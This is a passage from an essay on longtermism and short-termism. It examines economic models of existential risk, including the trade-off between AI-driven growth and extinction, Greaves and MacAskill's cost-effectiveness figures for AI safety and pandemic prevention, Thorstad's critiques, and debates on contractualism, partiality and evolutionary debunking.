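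How much consumption people will give up for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 2, doubling consumption from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 units of satisfaction, and doubling it again adds only 0.25. But being alive becomes more valuable as life gets better. So while people are poor, they accept risky technologies in order to consume more, and the danger rises. Once they are rich, staying alive matters more to them than consuming more, and the danger falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve.

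Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough, which in the model requires γ to be greater than 1. A risk that stays at 0.1 per cent a year will eventually destroy everyone, whereas one that starts at 0.1 per cent and shrinks by 2 per cent a year leaves about a 95 per cent chance of surviving for ever.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulated a case with γ at 1.5, economic growth of 2 per cent a year and a current risk of about 0.1 per cent a year. The risk peaks around 2049, and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. The decision-maker discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, so a year of good life a century from now counts for less than a seventh as much as one today. The result is encouraging for short-termists because fairly impatient people still create a chance of indefinite survival, but they also accept a 35 per cent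 chance of ruin. In the model, a more patient decision-maker would spend more on safety at the same level of wealth.

Faster growth can also help. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period. This result depends on the danger coming from existing technologies. If the danger comes from inventing new ones, faster growth could raise or lower the risk.

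The model's most important assumption is that a single planner chooses x for the whole of civilisation, so nobody free-rides or fears a rival. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft, objected that fear of conquest can drive governments to build dangerous weapons however rich their citizens are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures could reverse their conclusion. The model therefore shows what rich people would want if they were already coordinated.

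*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers some evidence for a "pivot to safety", noting that health care has taken a sharply rising share of spending and that research on alternative energy has also grown. The health figures are weaker support than they seem, because someone who pays for a heart operation gets the benefit personally, while most of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to other people.

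### Harms that come too late to matter

Present self-interest protects future people only when the same act also helps people alive today, so it fails to protect them from harms that are slow to arrive. Suppose something we do now will cause a catastrophe in 150 years unless this generation stops. Almost nobody alive today will be alive then. Shulman and Thornley could assign 80 per cent of the benefit to living Americans because the catastrophe they considered was only ten years away.

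Wright's short-termists care about their grandchildren, who will care about their own. This chain of concern protects even distant generations if each generation can still fix a problem once it threatens someone they love, but not if the best or only chance to act comes several generations earlier.

Cost-benefit analysis does a little better, because governments do count future citizens, though at a discount. American regulators have used rates from 2 to 7 per cent. A life worth $7 million today is worth about $8,000 if saved in 100 years at a 7 per cent rate, and nearly $1 million at 2 per cent. The choice of rate can therefore decide whether a slow threat gets any attention.

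Small gains that build up slowly have the same problem. Alexander gives the example of raising economic growth by 0.01 percentage points a year. After fifty years people would be about 0.5 per cent richer, which few would notice, but after a thousand years they would be about 10 per cent richer. MacAskill worries more that people might make AI safe and then use it to lock in poor values permanently. If the arrangement suited those alive at the time, they would have no selfish reason to prevent it.

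Some protective measures would do little for people alive today, even if disaster struck tomorrow. A refuge stocked so that a few thousand survivors could rebuild civilisation might save humanity's future, but it would save hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley propose also counting what citizens would willingly pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges. Shulman and Thornley don't think longtermists should press for more than this, in public or in private, partly because longtermists ought to respect their fellow citizens' preferences, and partly because people will cooperate more readily with a movement they trust not to overreach.

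This compromise no longer relies on self-interest alone. How much it protects future people depends on how much living people care about them, which can change. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The figure rose to 50 per cent when respondents were asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they were asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Longtermist arguments might therefore change what a democracy is willing to pay for, although the respondents did not have to pay for anything.

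### Gambling everyone's future for a higher income

People alive today may simply be indifferent to a slow harm, but they have a reason to endanger humanity when the risk comes with a large reward.

The economist Charles Jones (2024) studies such a choice in *The AI Dilemma*, asking when people should continue with AI if it brings rapid growth but might kill everyone. SIEPR's *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from a Stanford research institute, describes a case with a 1 per cent risk of extinction every year. People whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their consumption (γ = 1) would accept about a one-in-three chance of killing everyone in return for a fifty-fold increase in consumption.

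A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year. With logarithmic satisfaction, each year of growth adds 0.1 to the value of every later year, however rich people already are. Suppose also that a year of life is worth 6 on this scale at present. Another year of AI brings a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, which at first costs 0.06, so people carry on. They stop when a year of life is worth 10, because the expected loss then equals the gain. That takes forty years. By then consumption has risen about fifty-fold, and the total risk they have run is

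1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup> ≈ 33 per cent.

Jones found that people become much more cautious if γ is 2 or more. In the same calculation with γ at 2, they would stop after four to five years, having accepted a risk of about 4 per cent for a rise in consumption of little more than half. If a year of life is worth 6 now, it could never be worth more than 7, however rich they became, so they would refuse any single gamble with more than a one-in-seven chance of extinction. Jones also reports that his findings extend to a "singularity", in which growth becomes explosive.

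Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard 1.5, which lies between these cases, as a central estimate of γ, so self-interest may give more protection than the one-in-three figure suggests. But even the cautious people accept a 4 per cent chance of extinction for a few years of rapid growth. A longtermist would count all that later generations could lose, and would normally accept only a much smaller risk. Jones's models also assume that a planner makes the choice, according to a summary of his lecture for Markus' Academy (2023). A company in a race might take a bigger risk than the public would want, because it keeps much of the profit while everybody shares the danger.

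The prospect of a longer life may be a stronger temptation than money. MacAskill warned that people who care only about the present might want to build AI as fast as possible because it could give them extremely long and happy lives. Suppose that a woman of seventy expects to live another fifteen years, and that a successful AI would give her sixty instead. If she counted only her own years, she would accept any risk of extinction below 75 per cent. She might refuse for the sake of her grandchildren, as Wright's short-termist probably would. But if developers waited twenty years to make the technology safer, she would probably die before she could benefit, whereas the delay would hardly affect people born a century from now.

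## What we owe to people who do not yet exist

A seventy-year-old woman who accepts a high risk of human extinction in return for a longer life may judge her own interests correctly and still do wrong, if she owes something to the people who would otherwise live after her. Short-termists say we have no obligation to pursue humanity's distant future, but the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have argued that we do.

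### The argument from numbers

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue roughly as follows:

1. The expected number of future people is vast.
2. Some things we could do now would bring those people far more expected benefit than anything could bring to people in the next hundred years. The best options are therefore among those that are nearly best for the far future.
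3. When so much is at stake, and choosing one of the best options breaks no serious moral rule and costs us fairly little, we ought to choose it.

If humanity stays on Earth, lasts about a million years, as a typical mammal species might, and has ten billion lives a century, there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future people. If humanity fills the Milky Way, there could be 10<sup>36</sup>, or far more if conscious computer programs are possible. The largest figure dominates any average, because even a 0.01 per cent chance of 10<sup>36</sup> lives adds 10<sup>32</sup> expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill use 10<sup>24</sup> as their main estimate, and also try 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>14</sup> so that their argument doesn't rest entirely on space settlement.

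They compare several projects with mosquito nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

| Expected lives (or equivalent) per $100 | 10<sup>24</sup> future people | 10<sup>18</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

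In the last column, only AI safety beats bed nets, and that row has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which is well below surveyed experts' estimates. They also assume, based only on their own judgement, that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes.

### If the danger never passes

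The table multiplies a small cut in risk by the whole of the future. That makes sense only if humanity would probably have that future once it escaped the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what happens if it wouldn't.

Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that the chance of extinction is r in every century. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)<sup>i</sup>, so the future is worth

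v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, that comes to only four centuries' worth of value, compared with 999 at 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks as they are. The chance of getting through this century rises from 1 − r to 1 − r + fr, which makes the future worth v(1 − r + fr)/r. The gain is

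v(1 − r + fr)/r − v(1 − r)/r = f·v.

The level of risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether it falls from 20 per cent to 10 or from 2 per cent to 1. When the risk is high, halving it is more likely to save humanity, but humanity can then expect less time before something else destroys it. Even removing this century's risk altogether gains no more than v, the value of one century.

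Longtermists often say that existential risk is alarmingly high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. In this model the first claim undermines the second. Assuming that the future improves over time raises the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from us, the gain from reducing this century's risk is f·v/r, where f is the fraction of the risk removed, v is the value of this century and r is the risk per century. Cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is then worth only half a century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever, with no growth in value, is worth five-ninths of a century.

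Some such work can still be worthwhile. Let v be ten billion lives and r be 20 per cent. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that each $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. In Thorstad's model that is worth 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100, which is twice what mosquito nets save. The pandemic spending they consider does much worse, because each life saved costs about $11 million. If the risk is high and constant, the comparison depends on how well each project works, and the size of the distant future hardly matters.

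### If the danger is temporary

Suppose instead that the risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. A humanity that gets through this century can then expect 10,000 centuries of value, counting this one:

v + v(0.9999/0.0001) = 10,000v.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of getting through it by 0.2f, so the gain is

0.2f × 10,000v = 2,000·f·v.

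Cutting the risk by a tenth is now worth 200 centuries instead of a tenth of one.

The period of danger has to be short for reducing the risk to have great value. If the 20 per cent risk lasts for ten centuries before it falls, the same cut is worth about 27 centuries. If the risk lasts for fifty centuries, the cut is again worth a tenth of a century. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should do everything possible to survive until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

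Thorstad doubts that the risk will soon fall so far. People who think it is high usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Those who hope that humanity will grow wiser seldom explain how that would make extinction thousands of times less likely. Space colonies would help protect us against asteroids, but an engineered disease or a hostile AI could probably travel between planets. Thorstad also doubts that growing wealth will buy enough safety, because the worst dangers come from technology rather than from how much people consume.

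*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, points out that some dangers come only once. If humanity survives the arrival of superintelligent AI, or if such AI turns out to be impossible, that danger may not recur. A friendly superintelligence might also suppress the other risks. Thorstad's paper defers discussion of the possibility that AI ends the dangerous period.

The reply's best point is that even a small chance of lasting safety greatly increases the expected gain. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk will fall to 0.01 per cent after this century, and a 95 per cent chance that it will stay at 20 per cent. The expected gain is then about 0.05 × 2,000·f·v + 0.95·f·v, or 101·f·v. When a reader asked why the chance should be 5 per cent and not 0.5 or 50, the writer admitted that it was a personal judgement. Even at 0.5 per cent, though, the gain would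 be about 11·f·v. The gain stays close to f·v only if we are nearly certain that lasting safety will not come, and nobody has grounds for that much confidence.

Thorstad's derivation therefore shows that a high risk does not by itself make reducing that risk astronomically valuable. It gives weaker grounds for expecting the gain to be small. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that correcting three common errors in such calculations brings the value well below leading estimates, perhaps far enough to threaten the moral case.

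### Effects that fade or cancel out

Even if humanity lasts for millions of years, our actions may make no predictable difference to its future. In his paper on the scope of longtermism, Thorstad reports that economists have often failed to find lasting effects of great events. Half a century after American bombing, the worst-hit parts of Japan and Vietnam no longer differed measurably from the least-hit parts in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Some effects seem to last longer, such as lower trust in the regions of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade, but researchers dispute many of these findings.

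Other effects last, but nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed Western history, but it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better. When the evidence is this weak, the possible good and bad effects largely cancel out in the expected value, which philosophers call "washing out", and near-term effects determine what is best.

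Tarsney sets out what an act needs in order to do much good in the long run. It must make some state of the world more likely, that state must be much better than the alternative, and both the state and the alternative must be lasting. People often forget that the alternative must last. A reform that somebody else would have made ten years later gains only ten years, however long it survives. Extinction meets this condition because it would never reverse itself.

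Greaves and MacAskill accept that the effects of many decisions fade over time, but argue that extinction is an exception. Thorstad agrees that the American search for asteroids may have been such an exception. They therefore disagree mostly about how many exceptions there are.

Tarsney finds that longtermism does well in his models if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some plausible assumptions this depends on tiny chances of astronomical benefits. Greaves and MacAskill consider this reliance on tiny probabilities one of the most likely places for their argument to fail. They describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die.

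They reply that a government doesn't face odds like that. On their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and people wear seat belts against smaller risks. They concede that a single donor giving $10,000 might have only a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and that we rarely act on chances so small. They also argue that any rule for ignoring tiny chances has strange results of its own, because anyone who follows it must at some point turn down a vastly larger benefit, however large, for being very slightly less likely.

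### Cluelessness

A more radical worry, which philosophers call cluelessness, is that we have no idea whether our acts will make the far future better or worse. In its simplest form, cluelessness causes little trouble for our decisions. A trip to the shops changes who meets whom, and so which children are born for centuries afterwards, but we can ignore this effect because we have no reason to expect those children to be better or worse than the ones they replace.

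Uncertainty about the long-term effects of our actions is harder to dismiss when we have real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. Research on dangerous viruses might prevent a plague or teach somebody how to cause one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be too pessimistic to think careful work on safety is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right for some projects, such as better protective masks, but much less clear for others.

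They also consider longtermists in the Middle Ages, who knew nothing of modern science and might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force. We may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we can only act on what we know, and that if we know too little, we can pay for research or save money for people who will know more. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin invested £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, to pay out over two centuries. By 1990 Boston's share had grown to almost $5 million and Philadelphia's to $2.3 million. But money is easier to preserve than the wisdom or intentions of whoever controls it, and medieval longtermists would presumably have left such a fund to the Church.

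The numbers are arbitrary too, as Greaves and MacAskill partly concede. In one of their examples, AI safety spending does less good than mosquito nets if there will be 10<sup>14</sup> future people, the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes only 0.001 per cent of that risk. They think it would be unreasonable to believe all three figures, but admit that this is contentious. With 10<sup>14</sup> future people, their own guess about what the money achieves leaves a large margin, since it could be 4,000 times too high before the nets did better. A 20 per cent risk of extinction in every century would use up nearly all of that margin, so how long the danger will last matters more than most of the other guesses.

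### From what is best to what we must do

Even if the best options are those that help the far future most, it doesn't follow that we have to choose them. Most people think morality forbids some acts even when they would do good, and permits us to favour our own lives and projects to some extent. Greaves and MacAskill accept both ideas, but think very high stakes override the lesser permissions.

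In wartime, many people accept that they may no longer insist on living with their families or avoiding danger. The longtermist's demands can be much lighter. Someone who has already decided to give away $1,000 loses nothing more by giving it to a different charity. Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view would have justified the guillotine, partly because there is nearly always another way to do a similar amount of long-term good. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. One reason to agree is that a government can change the odds of a catastrophe far more than a private person can.

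Some philosophers reply that stakes of this kind don't create duties, because our choices affect who will exist. This is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country adopts a cheap fuel that will poison its groundwater in 200 years. The policy also changes where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive. Nobody living there two centuries later would have existed if the country had chosen differently. If their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off than they would have been, so it is hard to say whom it wronged.

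Greaves and MacAskill answer that this reasoning would also undermine the case for climate policy. Most of the people climate change will harm are not yet born, and any serious policy will change who they are, yet governments clearly ought to act. This example shows that the reasoning is flawed but doesn't explain why. One explanation is that we should care how well people's lives go, whoever they turn out to be. Another is that people have rights, such as a right to safe water, which we can violate before they are born, even if they are later glad to be alive.

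A short-termist can accept the explanation from rights without conceding much. It supports a duty not to poison the water of people who will exist, but no duty to make sure that anyone will. On views that count an outcome as worse only if it is worse for somebody, the absence of future generations is not in itself bad, though extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed. Greaves and MacAskill therefore put more weight on AI when addressing these views. If a dictator used AI to entrench a cruel regime, a large population would exist with or without the regime, but its lives would go much worse under it.

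Chappell's *In defense of stakes sensitivity* argues that we have a reason to bring happy people into existence. We can avoid creating a miserable child for that child's sake, even though no such child exists if we succeed. Chappell sees no reason in principle why we couldn't also create a happy person for that person's sake. Many people accept the point about misery but reject the one about happiness, and philosophers have struggled for decades to explain why. Moving from a claim about value to a claim about duty is easier to defend when the danger is a bad future than when it is a future without people.

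### The complaints of future people

Curran argues in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* that longtermism is largely incompatible with contractualism, a theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists ask whether we could justify our conduct to each person it affects. In the theory's usual form, they compare complaints one at a time and don't add them up, so a million people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

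Longtermists face a problem if many small claims can't add up to outweigh a much stronger one. Suppose $1 billion buys bed nets for 100 million children and saves 250,000 of them. Each child's risk of death falls by 1 in 400. If the same money goes to AI safety and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, no future person's prospects improve by more than that. Each child's claim is about 250 times as strong as any future person's, and on this view the number of future people can't make up the difference. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that this problem arises for anyone who doubts that we should add up small claims when deciding what to do. She thinks it remains whether we look at people's chances beforehand or at what eventually happens to them.

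Greaves and MacAskill point to duties that seem to depend on adding small benefits together. A British man deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could barely improve any other person's chances, and the same is true of someone deciding whether to vote or to cut their carbon emissions. Yet in some such cases people are surely obliged to act. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because none of these people had to give up a chance to save many identified lives.

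Short-termists should be careful with this objection because it also applies to people alive today. The AI spending cuts each living person's risk by only 1 in 100,000, so if small chances make complaints weak, theirs are weak too. The objection would then count against protecting our contemporaries from rare disasters whenever the money could buy mosquito nets instead.

In *Staking Our Future*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen examines the step from an outcome's value to a duty to bring it about. A commenter on Chappell's essay attributes to Mogensen the objection that adding up benefits may be the right way to judge how good an outcome is but the wrong way to judge how much reason we have to bring it about. Chappell finds this combination odd because people might then have a duty to do something they ought to hope they fail to do.

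### How much may we favour our own time?

People may give extra weight to those close to them, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that some plausible accounts of partiality extend this to one's contemporaries, but they doubt that it makes enough difference. Assuming 10<sup>18</sup> future people, preventing pandemics would still do eight times as much good as providing mosquito nets, even if everyone beyond our great-grandchildren counted for a thousandth as much as a living person.

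The result is very different if the weight never stops falling. If each generation counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, all generations together, including ours, count for only ten times as much as ours alone, even if humanity lasts for ever. Schwitzgebel's idea that concern fades with each generation could therefore defeat the argument if concern never levels off. But it is hard to see why it wouldn't. My descendants sixty generations from now will be strangers to me, just like those six hundred generations from now. If partiality depends on relationships, it should level off once everyone is equally a stranger.

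In his chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, Stefan Riedener gives a different reason to care less about people in the far future. He argues that caring about them as much as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. This is plausible as a limit on what can occupy a person's thoughts, but it applies less well to a finance ministry, which has no life that could become less authentic or meaningful.

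A related worry is that morality may demand too much of us. If every pound could do vastly more good in the far future, perhaps we ought to give up nearly everything. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a limit on how much morality can require, rich societies are nowhere near it. That justifies doing more than we do now, but it doesn't establish where the limit is. Thorstad adds that a persistently high risk of extinction would reduce the demand, because sacrifices for the future would then be less likely to benefit anyone.

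### Care that starts from the living

Some philosophers think this approach has the wrong starting point. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that we will live out our normal lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most of us would be appalled, and that much of what we do would come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher or a political reformer might see little reason to carry on. The example suggests that part of the value of our lives depends on other people living after us.

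In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that we have reasons to want humanity to survive and flourish because we love it and value things that we want to last. These reasons don't require anyone to count future lives. They suit short-termists because they make concern for the future one of the interests of people now alive. But they may not extend very far into the future. Few people find their work pointless because the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. People with this kind of attachment seem to want humanity to continue with no end in sight, which gives little guidance about the year one million.

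Joseph Heath, another philosopher, bases what we owe future people on cooperation. In *The Structure of Intergenerational Cooperation* (2013), he argues that generations overlap, so each one can deal with the next. This is his reply to the objection that we have no dealings with future people because they can't do anything for us. Suppose that supporting the old takes 10 units from each working generation, and that being supported in old age is worth 30. Anyone who gives old age more than a third of the weight of the present gains by contributing, as long as the next generation will refuse to support people who didn't contribute. The arrangement can continue forever without anyone having to care about people born after their own death. Like the traders' repeated game, it could break down if everyone knew which generation would be the last.

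Stephen Gardiner's work on climate change gives a reason to doubt that overlap between generations is enough. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), he describes goods that benefit the people who use them but cause most of their harm much later. A generation that burns a cheap fuel may harm neither itself nor its children, so the people who could withhold its pensions have no reason to complain. The next generation faces the same temptation, and the damage builds up for people who are not yet alive to object.

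Overlapping generations could in principle enforce a rule against passing burdens on to later generations, but they could equally sustain a custom of doing so. No generation has a self-interested reason to start the better custom, so somebody has to care about the people who will live much later.

### Is there a duty to do the best we can?

Charlotte Franziska Unruh, whom Chappell quotes and criticises, rejects the principle that very high stakes oblige us to choose an option close to the best. She thinks the duty to help others is inherently limited. In her view, we must help often enough, but we may choose whom to help and how, and we have no general duty to do whatever is best for others, even when doing so would require little sacrifice.

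Chappell replies with the example of a drowning stranger. You could send a robot to the rescue by pressing a button, without sacrificing anything. It would be indecent not to press it because your own cause is music. If a second button would support the arts, and only the first button you pressed would have any effect, some people might think you could choose the arts over one life. Hardly anyone would think you could choose the arts if the rescue button would prevent a genocide.

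These cases show that everyone's interests give us some reason to act, and that the number of people affected can matter a great deal. They don't show that we must do our best when it requires sacrifice, because pressing a button requires none. In the genocide case, the stakes are also enormous and the outcome is nearly certain, while the longtermist's options usually have only a tiny chance of success.

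Chappell's second defence is that good people don't ask only what they can get away with, so even if there is no duty, it is better to do more good. Unruh had anticipated this, and finds it unclear what difference the larger stakes make if helping the present and helping the future both go beyond duty. Chappell answers that they still affect which choice is most worth making. That seems right, and it should matter to anyone deciding where to donate. But it doesn't refute the short-termist premise, which is only that we have no obligation.

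A more modest duty would be to avoid foreseeable serious harm to later people and to leave them enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that each generation must save what is needed to establish and preserve just institutions, and that once these are secure it need not save more. Such a duty has a stopping point, so it avoids most of the worry about demanding too much of people now. Karnofsky's warning about maximising gives even ambitious altruists a reason to favour it. A generation would still breach this duty if it took a one-in-three chance of extinction to become rich, because it would not be leaving its successors enough.

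### Where these attitudes come from

An attitude can evolve over a very long time and serve people well without being right. Short-termists might point out that concern for family and neighbours has this kind of history, but so does hostility to outsiders, which often served the groups that practised it.

The history may even count against the attitude. An evolutionary debunking argument, a form of argument the philosopher Guy Kahane analysed in 2011, has two premises, that evolution explains why we hold a belief and that it would have given us the belief whether or not it was true. If both are correct, our finding the belief convincing is poor evidence for it. Parents who favoured their own children left more descendants, and would have done so even if distant strangers mattered just as much. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek have used this kind of reasoning to defend impartial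 concern for everyone, which natural selection seems less likely to have produced directly.

In 2025, contributors to an online forum debated whether the same argument works against longtermists, many of whom believe that reducing the risk of extinction is good for the far future overall. The contributor who began the debate pointed out that two well-informed people could consider every argument about this and still disagree because they weigh the arguments differently. The contributor suggested that optimists may weigh them as they do because hopeful people tended to have more children, rather than because they have noticed something true, but didn't claim that this possibility was strong enough to refute the optimists.

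Chappell, who took part, thought that the origin of a belief mattered very little. Evolution also disposes us to believe that pain is bad, and that belief is true. Every philosophical belief has causes unrelated to its truth, including the belief that we should distrust beliefs with such causes. In his view, we can only examine the belief itself in light of everything else we think. The two eventually agreed on where they differed. Chappell thinks people may reasonably keep starting points that they cannot justify to others by any neutral test, whereas the other contributor wanted some sign that such judgements track the truth.

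Another critic asked for evidence that evolution had favoured optimism about the distant future. Nobody has shown that such beliefs are heritable, and it is just as easy to invent a story in which evolution favoured pessimism or indifference. Many people also feel neutral about creating extra happy lives, which would be surprising if evolution had given us a strong preference for creating them. The same critic thought special duties to family were a better target for debunking, because biologists have studied favouritism towards kin in many species.

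If so, debunking arguments are risky for short-termists, because the evolutionary origin of their own attitudes is better documented. But debunking a belief only removes a reason for holding it and doesn't show that the belief is false. Parents may have other good reasons to put their children first, such as the value of the relationship itself. Someone who found debunking convincing in both cases would have less reason to discount distant people and less reason to think that a longer future would be better.

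One participant noticed that people in these debates often confuse two harms of extinction, the deaths of everyone alive and the absence of everyone who would have come later. Doubts about whether the future would go well affect only the second harm, because killing eight billion people would wrong them however the next million years would have gone.
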